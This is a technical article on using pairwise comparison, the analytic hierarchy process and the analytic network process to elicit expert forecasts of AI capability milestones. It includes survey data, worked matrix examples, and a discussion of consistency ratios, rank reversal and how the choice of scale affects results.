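# Pairwise-comparison methods for eliciting expert judgments about AI capability milestones

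## What experts are asked about AI milestones, and what comparing in pairs would change

An AI capability milestone is a specified task, together with a test for whether any AI system has done it yet. Beating the strongest human players at Go is a past example. Governments, funders and AI companies want to know when later milestones will be reached, and much of the evidence they have is expert judgment.

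Pairwise comparison is one way to collect expert judgment. The expert compares two items at a time instead of naming a date. She says which item has more of some property, such as difficulty or likelihood, and in some versions how many times more. A calculation then turns her answers into a scale. The versions that matter most here are the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, and his later extension, the analytic network process (ANP), which allows factors and outcomes to influence each other.

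People who study AI timelines normally ask experts about milestones directly, which is simpler than having them compare pairs. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known series of surveys, and its *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One of its 39 task milestones was building an entire payment-processing website from scratch. A task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get it done in under a year if it chose to.

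Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and estimated in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. The other half were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability for each. Each respondent thus produced three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%. For the payment website, that year was 2028 or earlier.

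### How wording moves the answer

The two formats produce different answers, although both elicit points on the same curve and should in principle agree. The survey's most ambitious milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of it 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

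Changing the description of the milestone shifts the forecasts even more. Some respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two dates should be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

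AI Impacts has since run a newer round of that survey. It collected answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The forecast dates moved closer again, and the gap narrowed but did not close. In the table, the figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues and those for 2024 from Portfolio.

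| Survey round | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 figures also have limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The answers were more than 18 months old on publication, which is a long time in this field. Portfolio also reports that the sample probably underweights researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names.

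Grace and colleagues do not know what produces the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. Only the question about tasks began with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Either difference could have made the date for occupations later, though seventy years is a large gap for question wording or order to explain. It probably also matters that 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations, in a survey that often gave variants of a question to different random groups. The format did not require anyone to compare the two answers.

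The forecasts for the near milestones and the distant one also changed by very different amounts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% dates for the 32 tasks common to both moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier.

Some of the variation in forecasts comes from how analysts process the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 answers by pooling the two questions, replacing the gamma curve with a more flexible one and taking the median forecast instead of the mean. The pooled forecast reaches 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The earlier analysis had not reached an 80% chance of automating all occupations until 2843.

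Some pollsters instead ask respondents to tick a bracket of years. In a poll of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026, 22.3% said artificial general intelligence already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. These percentages cannot extend the AI Impacts series, because the sample was small and the poll used a much looser definition, which required only a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person.

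### Comparing two milestones at a time

Suppose instead that one researcher compares both milestones directly, saying which comes first and how many times as far away the other is. To reproduce the 2023 averages of 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations, she would have to say that the occupations are almost four times as far away as the tasks that make them up, and many people would presumably balk at that. She would see the conflict while she could still resolve it, although the comparison would not show which date was wrong.

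The idea is old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment" for properties that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of a crime. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, and that these impressions scatter around an average in a normal distribution. Two items that lie far apart will nearly always come out in the same order, while two that lie close together will often swap places. The share of judges who pick one over the other therefore indicates the distance between them. In the simplest version, where all items scatter equally and independently,

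P(i over j) = Φ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where s is an item's position on the scale, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. If 84% of judges call milestone A harder than milestone B, the two lie about one unit apart. If the judges split evenly, A and B share a position.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a handier model in 1952. Each item has a positive strength π, and

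P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If 75% of experts expect A before B, A has three times the strength of B. If 75% also expect B before C, A has nine times the strength of C, and 90% of experts should expect A before C. Analysts can compare that prediction with the experts' actual answers.

Neither model estimates the time between milestones. "Three times the strength" describes how the experts' answers are split between two milestones. If all the experts agree that A comes before B, the estimated gap on the model's scale becomes infinite, whether they expect a month or a century between the two.

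Saaty instead had the judge state the ratio herself, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme difference). A single expert can then produce a scale, because the distances between items no longer depend on disagreement within a group. She also answers more questions than the scale requires, so her answers can be checked against each other. If she puts A at twice B, and B at three times C, she should put A at six times C. AHP uses the whole table of ratios to calculate a weight for each item and a consistency ratio, which compares the inconsistency of her answers with that of random ones.

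There are two decent reasons to think that relative questions are easier than absolute ones. First, much of what makes a date uncertain affects every milestone. The dates when machines will replace surgeons and AI researchers both depend on investment, chip supply, regulation and the absence of a major war. If everything takes twice as long as expected, both waits double, but the ratio between them doesn't change. Second, comparison draws on knowledge that specialists are more likely to have. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Such a person may see clearly that one task requires everything another does and more, yet have no idea when machines will do either.

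These are arguments, not experimental results. The first relies on shared uncertainty cancelling out of the ratio, but anyone who wants a date still has to resolve that uncertainty. Converting ratios back to years requires an anchor item whose date or distance is already known, and any error in the anchor carries over to every other item.

One question in the 2023 survey comes close to this procedure. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what fraction of the progress to human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. If someone has spent ten years in a field and answers "a third", the remaining progress would take another twenty years. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave for all tasks and far below the 93 they gave for all occupations. This projection assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said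 progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

Comparing in pairs could also try the experts' patience, since the survey's 39 tasks would make 741 pairs. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent four tasks, which would make six pairs.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An expert's answers can be perfectly consistent with each other and still be wrong. Forecasters therefore look at calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

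The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures more than calibration. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose seven of ten milestones arrive by their deadlines. One forecaster gave all ten a 70% chance, so her Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't distinguish the milestones that arrived from those that did not. Another forecaster gave 90% to the seven that arrived and 10% to the other three, for a score of 0.01. His calibration is slightly off, because everything he called 90% likely happened, but his forecasts are far more useful.

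A ratio judgment, such as "A is twice as far away as B", has to be converted into a probability before it can be given a Brier score. A probability that A will arrive before B needs no conversion. It also has a practical advantage over a dated forecast because the question can be resolved as soon as either milestone arrives, whereas "A by 2050" can stay open until 2050.

### What researchers have tried on AI

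Pairwise methods barely figure in reviews of AI forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, concentrates on expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on computing power, and the extrapolation of measured trends, and does not list AHP or ANP among them. The report also shows how the meaning of a milestone can shift, since it describes "full automation of labor" as requiring economic deployment, although Grace's respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption.

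In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of forecasting specialists to propose methods and then rate them from 1 to 5. One of the 29 methods was a "conceptual progress acceleration survey", which would use pairwise comparisons. Judging by its name, it would measure whether ideas in AI are arriving faster, not when a milestone will be reached. It scored 3.78 for importance (the average was 3.64) and 3.7 for feasibility (the average was 3.88). Forecasting tournaments scored only 2.99 for importance. However, at most five people rated the pairwise survey, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that the panel may not have understood it well.

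No published study appears to have used ANP to estimate when an AI milestone will be reached, though an obscure thesis or conference paper may exist. The evidence for and against the method therefore has to come from other fields.

AHP has at least reached the subject of AI. Srdjevic (2025), in *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI*, had academics and four chatbots compare six challenges that AI poses to society, which makes 15 comparisons each. Of 44 completed questionnaires he discarded six as too inconsistent. The remaining 38 people gave almost half of the total weight to two challenges, data privacy and ethics. The study contains no dates or probabilities. It does show what the consistency check can and cannot catch:

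- Fourteen of the 38 had consistency ratios above 0.10, the customary limit, and two were near 0.26. They stayed in the analysis.
- The most consistent person, with a ratio of exactly zero, had entered 1 in every cell, on the view that all six challenges mattered equally.
- The chatbots contradicted themselves less than the people did (0.061 on average, against 0.093) and reached a different ranking. The people placed regulation and governance third, and the chatbots placed it last.
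- The instructions translated "strongly more important" as 5 in one example and as 7 in the next.

We can eventually observe whether an AI milestone arrives, so we can check the results of choosing one method over another, which isn't possible for rankings of societal challenges. One position is to trust experts' ratio judgments if they pass a consistency test. A second is to ask experts for probabilities, score them as the questions resolve, and rely on the experts who score well. A third is to trust measured trends, such as the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and use experts only to interpret those trends.

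## The analytic hierarchy process: from paired judgments to weights

Saaty designed AHP for decisions that depend on things nobody can measure, such as how much a city's cultural life should count against its job market. Saaty (2004), in *Decision Making*, argues that people understand things only by comparing them with other things. Even someone who rates a single object on a scale is comparing it with objects she remembers. In his view, the numbers she assigns directly are arbitrary, and she can't sensibly add them across criteria because each criterion has its own scale. If she instead compares two objects at a time and says how many times more of a property one of them has, her answers need no unit. She also compares each object with several others, so a single bad judgment matters less.

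The property being compared can be importance, preference or likelihood. Saaty's example of likelihood is a person's chance of being elected president. He also sketches a general hierarchy for prediction problems, so forecasting is one of the uses he intended. The hierarchy runs from time horizons at the top, through constraints and the parties' aims, down to possible scenarios.

### Turning judgments into weights

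Suppose an expert is considering a coding milestone, such as an AI system that can maintain a large piece of software for a month without help. She compares three things that might bring it about: more computing power ("compute"), better algorithms, and better training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and receives a score. For each pair, she decides which matters more and picks a number from Saaty's scale, where 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more. Even numbers are for judgments in between.

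She judges compute to be 2 times as important as algorithms and 4 times as important as environments, and algorithms to be 3 times as important as environments. The analyst enters these numbers in a square table, or matrix, in which each cell compares the row's item with the column's item. The diagonal contains ones because it compares each item with itself. The cells below the diagonal contain the reciprocals of those above it, so if compute is 4 times as important as environments, environments are 1/4 as important as compute.

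| | Compute | Algorithms | Environments | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.558 |
| Algorithms | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.320 |
| Environments | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.122 |

Her answers are not quite consistent. Two of them imply that compute is 2 × 3 = 6 times as important as environments, but she said 4. If her answers were consistent, all three columns of judgments would have the same proportions, and any of them would supply the weights. Instead, compute's share is 57% of the compute column, 60% of the algorithms column and 50% of the environments column. The analyst has to find a compromise, and there are two common ways to do it.

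The geometric mean is the simpler method. The analyst multiplies the numbers in each row and takes the cube root (or the nth root for n items). For compute, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2. The other rows give 1.145 and 0.437. The analyst then divides each result by the sum of all three to get the weights in the table.

Saaty's own method uses the principal eigenvector, which an analyst can find by repetition. She starts by giving all three items equal weight. She multiplies each number in a row by the current weight of the item in that column, adds up the row, and rescales the three totals so that they sum to 1. Then she does the same with the new weights. After one round the weights are 0.535, 0.344 and 0.121, after two they are 0.560, 0.319 and 0.121, and they soon settle at the values in the table. From then on, each round multiplies every weight by the same factor before rescaling. In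 symbols,

A w = λmax w

where A is the matrix, w is the list of weights and λmax is that factor, the principal eigenvalue.

With three items, the eigenvector and geometric mean methods always give the same weights. With more items they can differ, and researchers have long argued over which to use. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, defend the eigenvector because it takes account of indirect comparisons, such as A's advantage over C by way of B. They say the geometric mean misses these and can put items in the wrong order. In practice the difference seems to be tiny. Budescu, Crouch and Morera (1996), in *A Multi-Criteria Comparison of Response Scales and Scaling Methods in the AHP*, applied both methods to 29 psychology students' judgments of rental apartments and found the resulting weights almost indistinguishable.

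### Checking the answers against each other

The same calculation shows how far an expert contradicts herself. If her answers are perfectly consistent, λmax equals n, the number of items. Any inconsistency makes it larger. The consistency index is

(λmax − n) / (n − 1)

For three items, λmax = 1 + d + 1/d, where d is the cube root of a quotient: the ratio that two of the answers imply, divided by the ratio the expert gave. Here those ratios are 6 and 4, so d is the cube root of 6/4, or 1.145. This makes λmax 3.018 and the index 0.0092.

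Saaty interpreted the consistency index by comparing it with the index that random answers produce. He filled 50,000 matrices with random values from the scale and averaged their consistency indices. This average, the random index, is 0.52 for three items, 0.89 for four and 1.49 for ten. The consistency ratio is the expert's index divided by the random index for the same number of items. In this example it is 0.0092 / 0.52, or about 0.018, which is well below the customary limit of 0.10.

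Now suppose that she gives the same answers about algorithms but judges environments to be twice as important as compute. Her answers are now circular, because she ranks compute above algorithms, algorithms above environments, and environments above compute. λmax rises to 3.726 and the consistency ratio to about 0.70. The analyst can still calculate weights, but they put algorithms (0.379) ahead of compute (0.331), although she said that compute was twice as important as algorithms.

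In Saaty's procedure, the expert corrects her own inconsistent judgments. The analyst finds the judgment that contributes most to the inconsistency, works out the range of values that would reduce the inconsistency, and asks the expert whether she could accept a value in that range. If she refuses, the analyst moves on to the next worst judgment. If she changes none of her judgments, they postpone the decision until she understands the problem better.

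With only three items, however, the analyst cannot tell which judgment is at fault. Each of the three differs from what the other two imply by the same factor, 12. The expert could resolve the circle in any of these ways, and each would bring the ratio down to about 0.05:

- She decides that compute is 3 times as important as environments. Compute then has the largest weight.
- She decides that environments are 2 times as important as algorithms. Environments then have the largest weight.
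- She decides that algorithms are 3 times as important as compute. Algorithms then have the largest weight.

All three revisions pass the test comfortably but lead to different conclusions about what drives the milestone, so a low consistency ratio after revision shows only that the expert has settled on a consistent set of judgments.

The limit of 0.10 is a rule of thumb. Saaty reasons that people need some inconsistency to change their minds, but that it should matter ten times less than consistency. For three items the rule is fairly lenient, because an answer passes if it is within a factor of about 2.6 of the value the other two imply. For example, if two answers imply a ratio of 6, the expert can give any whole number from 3 to 9 for the third and still pass.

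Circular judgments are not always mistakes. Saaty points out that in sport, team A may beat team B, and B beat C, and C still beat A. An expert's views on importance could also form a circle if she has a different kind of importance in mind for each pair. Waiting times can't form a circle, because if one milestone is further off than a second, and the second is further off than a third, the first must be further off than the third. The consistency check is therefore more informative when experts compare milestones by how far off they are than when they compare drivers by importance.

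### Adding a second level

To compare how close the milestones are, the expert needs a hierarchy with at least two levels, because weights for the three drivers don't rank the milestones on their own. She compares the drivers with each other, then compares the milestones with each other under each driver. For each milestone, the analyst multiplies its weight under each driver by that driver's weight and adds the products.

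Saaty illustrates this with one person's choice among four American cities. She gave family a weight of 0.433, jobs 0.305, culture 0.152, housing 0.072 and transport 0.038. Pittsburgh scored very well on family (0.635) and badly on jobs (0.087). Its overall score, the sum of its five scores weighted by criterion, was 0.385, ahead of Boston's 0.275.

A hierarchy of this kind assumes that influence runs only downwards, from drivers to milestones. The analytic network process drops this assumption. The hierarchy's results are also only shares that add up to 1, so converting them into dates requires an anchor item.

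### Ten milestones make 45 pairs

A full comparison of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, which is 45 for ten milestones. If the expert compares the ten milestones under each of three drivers, and the drivers with each other, the total is 138. Saaty recommends comparing no more than about seven items at a time, partly because the judgment that needs changing is hard to find in larger sets.

Deriving weights for n milestones takes at least n − 1 comparisons. With ten milestones, an expert could compare one of them with each of the other nine. But those nine answers cannot contradict each other, so the analyst could not check the expert's consistency.

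In *Stability of Ranking-Dependent Pair-Wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk (2026) examine compromises in which the expert first ranks the items roughly, then compares all of them with either the best and the worst item or the best and the second best. Either pattern takes 2n − 3 comparisons for n items, or 17 for ten milestones. That is eight more than the minimum, and the extra comparisons serve as a check.

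Tsyganok and colleagues simulated expert errors to see which pattern of comparisons distorted the weights least. When they assumed that experts make equally large errors on every pair, comparing everything with the top two items worked best. When they assumed that errors occur mostly between items close together in the ranking, a third pattern, which starts with the items furthest apart, worked best. No real experts took part, so the simulation can't show which assumption is right. The second seems more plausible for milestones, since it is usually easier to compare a milestone expected next year with a distant one than to separate two that both look about five years away.

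Experts also leave gaps because they don't know the answer. The analyst can fill a gap by multiplying a chain of other answers that links the two items. If the expert in the example had not compared compute with environments, her other answers would imply a ratio of 2 × 3 = 6, and the weights would be 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. In a larger matrix, several chains may link the same two items, and the analyst can take the geometric mean of the ratios they imply. In 1987, Patrick Harker proposed instead setting each missing answer equal to the ratio of the two items' final weights and solving for all the weights at once.

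A comparison filled in from the expert's other answers adds no new information. It agrees with those answers by construction, so a matrix with many filled gaps tends to make the expert look more consistent than she is. Anyone who reports a consistency ratio should say how many of the comparisons the expert made herself.

### Pooling several experts

To combine several experts' judgments, Saaty takes the geometric mean of their answers to each comparison, because an arithmetic mean can contradict itself. Suppose one expert judges compute to be 4 times as important as environments and another judges environments to be 4 times as important as compute. The arithmetic mean of 4 and 1/4 is 2.125 whichever driver comes first in the question, so each driver would be about twice as important as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. János Aczél and Saaty proved that, under a few reasonable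 conditions, the geometric mean is the only average that avoids this contradiction. The analyst can also give some experts more influence than others, or let each expert complete her own weights and then combine those.

Pooling hides disagreement. Two experts' pooled answer can be 1 because both think the drivers are equally important or because they hold opposite views. Pooling can also hide inconsistency. If one expert gives the circular answers described above and a colleague gives the exact reverse of each, both have a consistency ratio of about 0.70, but their pooled answers are all 1, which is perfectly consistent. Analysts should therefore check each person's answers before pooling. They should also publish the spread along with the average, because disagreement among experts is often the most useful thing a forecasting study can report.

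Freerk Lootsma objected in 1993 that pooled weights can contradict a group's unanimous judgment. If every expert gave the answers in the circular example, all of them would rate compute above algorithms, but the group's weights would still put algorithms first. Saaty and colleagues reply that if the members have agreed to the procedure, its result is as valid as any other. That may be enough for a committee that has to choose something, but agreeing to a procedure does not make a forecast correct. The problem does not arise when each expert's own answers are consistent.

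### Adding a milestone can reorder the others

The most famous objection to AHP is rank reversal. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear constructed an example with three criteria and three alternatives in which adding a copy of one alternative changed the order of the others. James Dyer used the same problem in 1990 to criticize the axioms of AHP and the way it combines weights across levels, as Saaty and colleagues recount.

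In a hypothetical example, an expert gives compute and algorithms equal weight and compares two milestones, one for household robots and one for coding. She judges that progress in compute favours the robot milestone by 3 to 1 and that progress in algorithms favours the coding milestone by 4 to 1. The robot milestone therefore scores 0.75 on compute and 0.20 on algorithms, for an average of (0.75 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.475. The coding milestone averages 0.525, so it ranks higher.

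The analyst then adds a second coding milestone that differs from the first only in programming language, and the expert judges it the same way. The three milestones now share the weight under each driver. Under compute, the robot milestone gets 0.60 and each coding milestone gets 0.20. Under algorithms, the robot milestone gets 0.11 and each coding milestone gets 0.44. Overall, the robot milestone has 0.356 and each coding milestone has 0.322. The robot milestone now ranks first, although the expert hasn't changed any of her judgments.

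Saaty and colleagues offer a technical remedy and a defence. The remedy, called the "ideal mode", divides the scores under each driver by the highest score instead of by their sum. The robot milestone then gets 0.625 and the coding milestone 0.667, and adding a copy changes neither number. They say all commonly used software includes this option.

They defend rank reversal by arguing that ranks sometimes should change. They borrow an example from Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley about a woman who slightly prefers hat *a* to hat *b*. When the shop assistant brings out a second hat identical to *a*, she may well buy *b*, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Saaty adds that reversals are uncommon. In his earlier work with Luis Vargas, the order stayed the same 92% of the time when they added an alternative inferior to an existing one.

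For forecasting, the merit of this defence depends on the question. If the expert is estimating when the coding milestone will arrive, or how likely it is by 2030, a near-copy on the list should make no difference, because a milestone, unlike a hat, doesn't lose value when it has duplicates. Rank reversal is an error here, and analysts should use the ideal mode.

A reversal can be legitimate if the question is which milestone will arrive first. Two coding milestones that arrive at practically the same time would split the original 52.5% chance, leaving about 26% each, and the robot milestone would lead with an unchanged 47.5%. AHP gets that order right but gives the robot milestone only 35.6%, so its shares are not a safe substitute for probabilities even when the reversal makes sense.

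Analysts should also choose the mode before they see the results. In Saaty's example, comparing the cities in pairs put Pittsburgh first in both modes. Rating the cities one at a time against fixed standards, which also prevents rank reversal, put Bethesda first. However, the criteria weights differed somewhat between the two exercises.

### What "twice as important" means

Stephen Watson and Anthony Freeling questioned in 1982 whether the comparisons in AHP have a clear meaning, and others have raised similar complaints since. In *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri summarise the critics' view that these ratio comparisons are especially ambiguous for things nobody can measure.

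The drivers in the worked example have this problem. "Compute is twice as important as algorithms" might mean that compute has contributed twice as much to past progress, that halving the growth of compute would delay the milestone twice as long as halving the pace of algorithmic progress, or that the next billion dollars would achieve twice as much if spent on chips instead of algorithms. An expert could reasonably give a different number for each, so two experts who both answer "2" may still disagree.

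Saaty and colleagues reply that comparison is a basic human ability, which people use long before they learn any theory of rational choice. They add that strength of preference is real and worth recording, since a vote shows which candidate someone prefers but not by how much. Both points are fair, but neither supplies the missing definition of what people are supposed to compare.

The objection is serious for weights on drivers but fairly minor for comparisons between milestones, as long as the analyst words the question precisely. Genest and M'lan (1996), in *Priorities Derived from Pairwise Preferences via Saaty's Method and the Bradley-Terry Model*, suggest reading a number on the scale as a ratio of wins to losses in repeated contests between two items. As in Bradley and Terry's model, a 3 for milestone A over milestone B then means a 75% chance that A comes first, which a forecaster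 can score directly. Alternatively, an expert could say how many times as long she expects to wait for B as for A.

### Why 1 to 9?

Saaty derives his scale from research on perception. The stronger a stimulus is, the more it has to increase before people notice. Each noticeable step multiplies the stimulus by the same factor, while the sensation grows by equal amounts. Dividing each sensation by the smallest one produces the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. He stops at 9 partly because people can distinguish low, medium and high, and then the same three levels within each.

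Critics have proposed other scales. Saaty and colleagues reply that these critics offer no proof or tests, and that Saaty and others have tested the 1 to 9 scale against many alternatives on problems with known answers. But a theory about how people notice differences in a stimulus is weak support for a scale that experts would use to compare algorithms with training environments.

Budescu and colleagues found that the choice of scale changed the results more than the choice of method for calculating weights. They converted the students' judgments about apartments to seven scales, including one on which the top answer was worth 3 instead of 9 and another on which it was worth 256. Compressed scales made the answers more consistent than widely spaced ones did, but separated the items less sharply. An expert who sticks to small numbers can therefore get a good consistency ratio while revealing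 very little.

The worked example shows the same pattern. On Saaty's scale, compute has a weight of 0.56. If each of the expert's answers really stands for its square root, the weight falls to 0.45, and if each stands for its square, it rises to 0.73. The order of the drivers doesn't change, so the choice of scale matters little for a ranking, but it does matter for converting the ratios into years.

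The scale itself also causes some inconsistency. An expert who thinks A is 8 times B and B is 8 times C would have to put A at 64 times C to be consistent, but the scale ends at 9. Budescu and colleagues counted 969 distinct sets of three judgments that an expert could give, only 45 of which are perfectly consistent.

Even without a limit on the ratios they can state, people may not state them accurately. In an experiment by Bernasconi and colleagues, 69 people estimated ratios whose true values the experimenters knew. For 47 of them, the answers departed systematically from the true ratios. Most understated the ratios, and by more as the ratios grew. These distortions caused more of the inconsistency in the answers than random error did. If experts judge waiting times the same way, their ratios will place distant milestones too close to the present.

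Bernasconi and colleagues suggest estimating each person's distortion and correcting for it, or warning people about the tendency before they answer. Milestone studies could do either by including a few comparisons with known answers. They could also drop the verbal scale, since waiting times have a unit and an expert can say "12 times as long". Saaty allows exact values when they come from measurement, and for items more than 9 times apart he recommends a chain of intermediate items. For example, he compares a cherry tomato with a large watermelon, almost 500 times its size, through a lime and a honeydew melon. A chain of milestones could connect next year to the middle of the century in the same way, but errors multiply along the chain. If the expert understates each of three ratios by 20%, the final ratio is about half its true size.

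## The analytic network process: feedback between causes, and dated forecasts

Influence in a hierarchy runs only from drivers to milestones, so an expert's beliefs about the milestones can't change the weights she gave the drivers. In AI progress, influence runs both ways. Investment pays for the chips and researchers that produce more capable systems, and those systems attract customers and investors, who pay for more chips. An expert who has to put investment above capability in a hierarchy can't record how capability affects investment.

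Saaty saw the hierarchy early on as a special case of systems with feedback. In *Axiomatic Foundation of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* he assumes that each level depends on the level directly above it, and derives this from a wider set of axioms for such systems. In *Axioms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) and its Generalization to Dependence*, Saaty and Kułakowski (2016) recommend a hierarchy when the criteria are independent of the alternatives, and a network when there is any dependence within or between the elements of the decision. Most questions about AI timelines would involve some such dependence, and so call for a network.

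The weights of the drivers may also depend on the date. If an AI system reaches a milestone within a year, the chips that companies have already ordered will probably be a major cause. If it takes six years, ideas that nobody has had yet could matter more. In a hierarchy, the expert gives compute a single weight for both cases, whereas in a network she can give it a different weight for each.

### Building the supermatrix

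The analyst first lists the elements of the problem and sorts them into groups, called clusters. She then draws a link wherever one element influences another. Links can run in either direction between clusters, or between elements of the same cluster.

This invented example uses the coding milestone again. One cluster contains two drivers, compute and algorithms. The other contains three time windows: 0–12, 12–36 and 36–84 months from now. Links run in both directions between the drivers and the windows.

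For each element, the expert compares the elements linked to it in pairs. The analyst turns her answers into priorities just as in AHP, with a consistency ratio for each set. The expert answers two kinds of question:

- Suppose compute is what drives the milestone. Which of two windows is likelier to contain it, and how many times likelier? Her answers give the three windows priorities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The same questions about algorithms give 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30.
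- Suppose an AI system reaches the milestone in the first 12 months. Which driver contributed more, and how many times more? Her answer gives compute a share of 0.7. For the two later windows, compute's share is 0.5 and 0.3.

That makes nine judgments, three for each driver and one for each window. The analyst enters the resulting priorities in one large table, the supermatrix. Each column holds the priorities that apply given the element at its head.

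| | Compute | Algorithms | 0–12 months | 12–36 months | 36–84 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Algorithms | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0–12 months | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12–36 months | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 36–84 months | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The priorities of the windows and the drivers depend on each other, so the analyst can't finish either cluster first. She can start with a guess and repeatedly recalculate each cluster from the other. If compute and algorithms each get 0.5, the windows get 0.450, 0.325 and 0.225. Averaging compute's three shares with those weights gives 0.7 × 0.450 + 0.5 × 0.325 + 0.3 × 0.225 = 0.545. Another round gives 0.549, where compute's share stays, and the windows settle at 0.465, 0.318 and 0.218. The starting guess doesn't affect the result. If the analyst first gives algorithms all the weight, compute's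 share goes from 0 to 0.500, 0.545 and 0.549.

ANP software gets the same result by repeatedly multiplying the supermatrix by itself. Its square shows the influence that elements have on each other over two links, its cube over three, and so on. In many networks the powers converge to a matrix with identical columns, called the limit supermatrix, and the analyst can read the final priorities from any column.

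In this example the powers of the supermatrix never converge, because every link leads from a driver to a window or from a window to a driver. High powers therefore alternate between two tables, which the analyst averages. Every column of the average gives compute 0.275, algorithms 0.225, and the windows 0.232, 0.159 and 0.109. Each cluster has half of the total, so doubling these numbers gives the priorities found by going round the loop, apart from rounding. Stan Lipovetsky has shown that raising the supermatrix to powers is equivalent to finding its principal eigenvector, the quantity Saaty uses for a single table of judgments. An analyst can therefore solve for the eigenvector directly instead of computing the powers.

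### Weighting the clusters

In the example, each column has priorities from only one cluster. In larger networks, a column often has priorities from several clusters. The priorities from each cluster add up to 1, so such a column adds up to 2 or more. This table is called an unweighted supermatrix, and its powers can grow without limit. To prevent this, the expert also compares the clusters with each other, and the analyst multiplies each block of priorities by its cluster's weight. Every column of the resulting weighted supermatrix adds up to 1.

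Suppose the expert says that the two drivers reinforce each other, since more compute lets researchers test more ideas and better algorithms make chips more worth buying. Each driver then gets a 1 in the other's column, because it is the only other driver, and both columns add up to 2. If the expert judges the windows to be three times as important as the link between the drivers, the analyst multiplies the windows' priorities by 0.75 and the new entries by 0.25. The compute column then has 0.25 for algorithms and 0.45, 0.19 and 0.11 for the windows.

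The powers of this supermatrix converge without averaging, because influence can now return to its starting point in two or three steps. Compute's share falls from 0.549 to 0.529, and the priority of the first window falls from 0.465 to 0.459.

### From windows to a date

To get a date, the analyst multiplies the midpoint of each window by its priority and adds the results. The midpoints of the three windows are 6, 24 and 60 months, so the original network gives

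6 × 0.465 + 24 × 0.318 + 60 × 0.218 ≈ 23.5 months

The expected wait depends heavily on where the last window ends. If the analyst moves that end from 84 months to 156, the window's midpoint moves from 60 to 96 and, with the same priorities, the expected wait rises from 23.5 months to about 31. An expert should give a longer window a higher priority, but people who think of it simply as "later" may not change their answers much.

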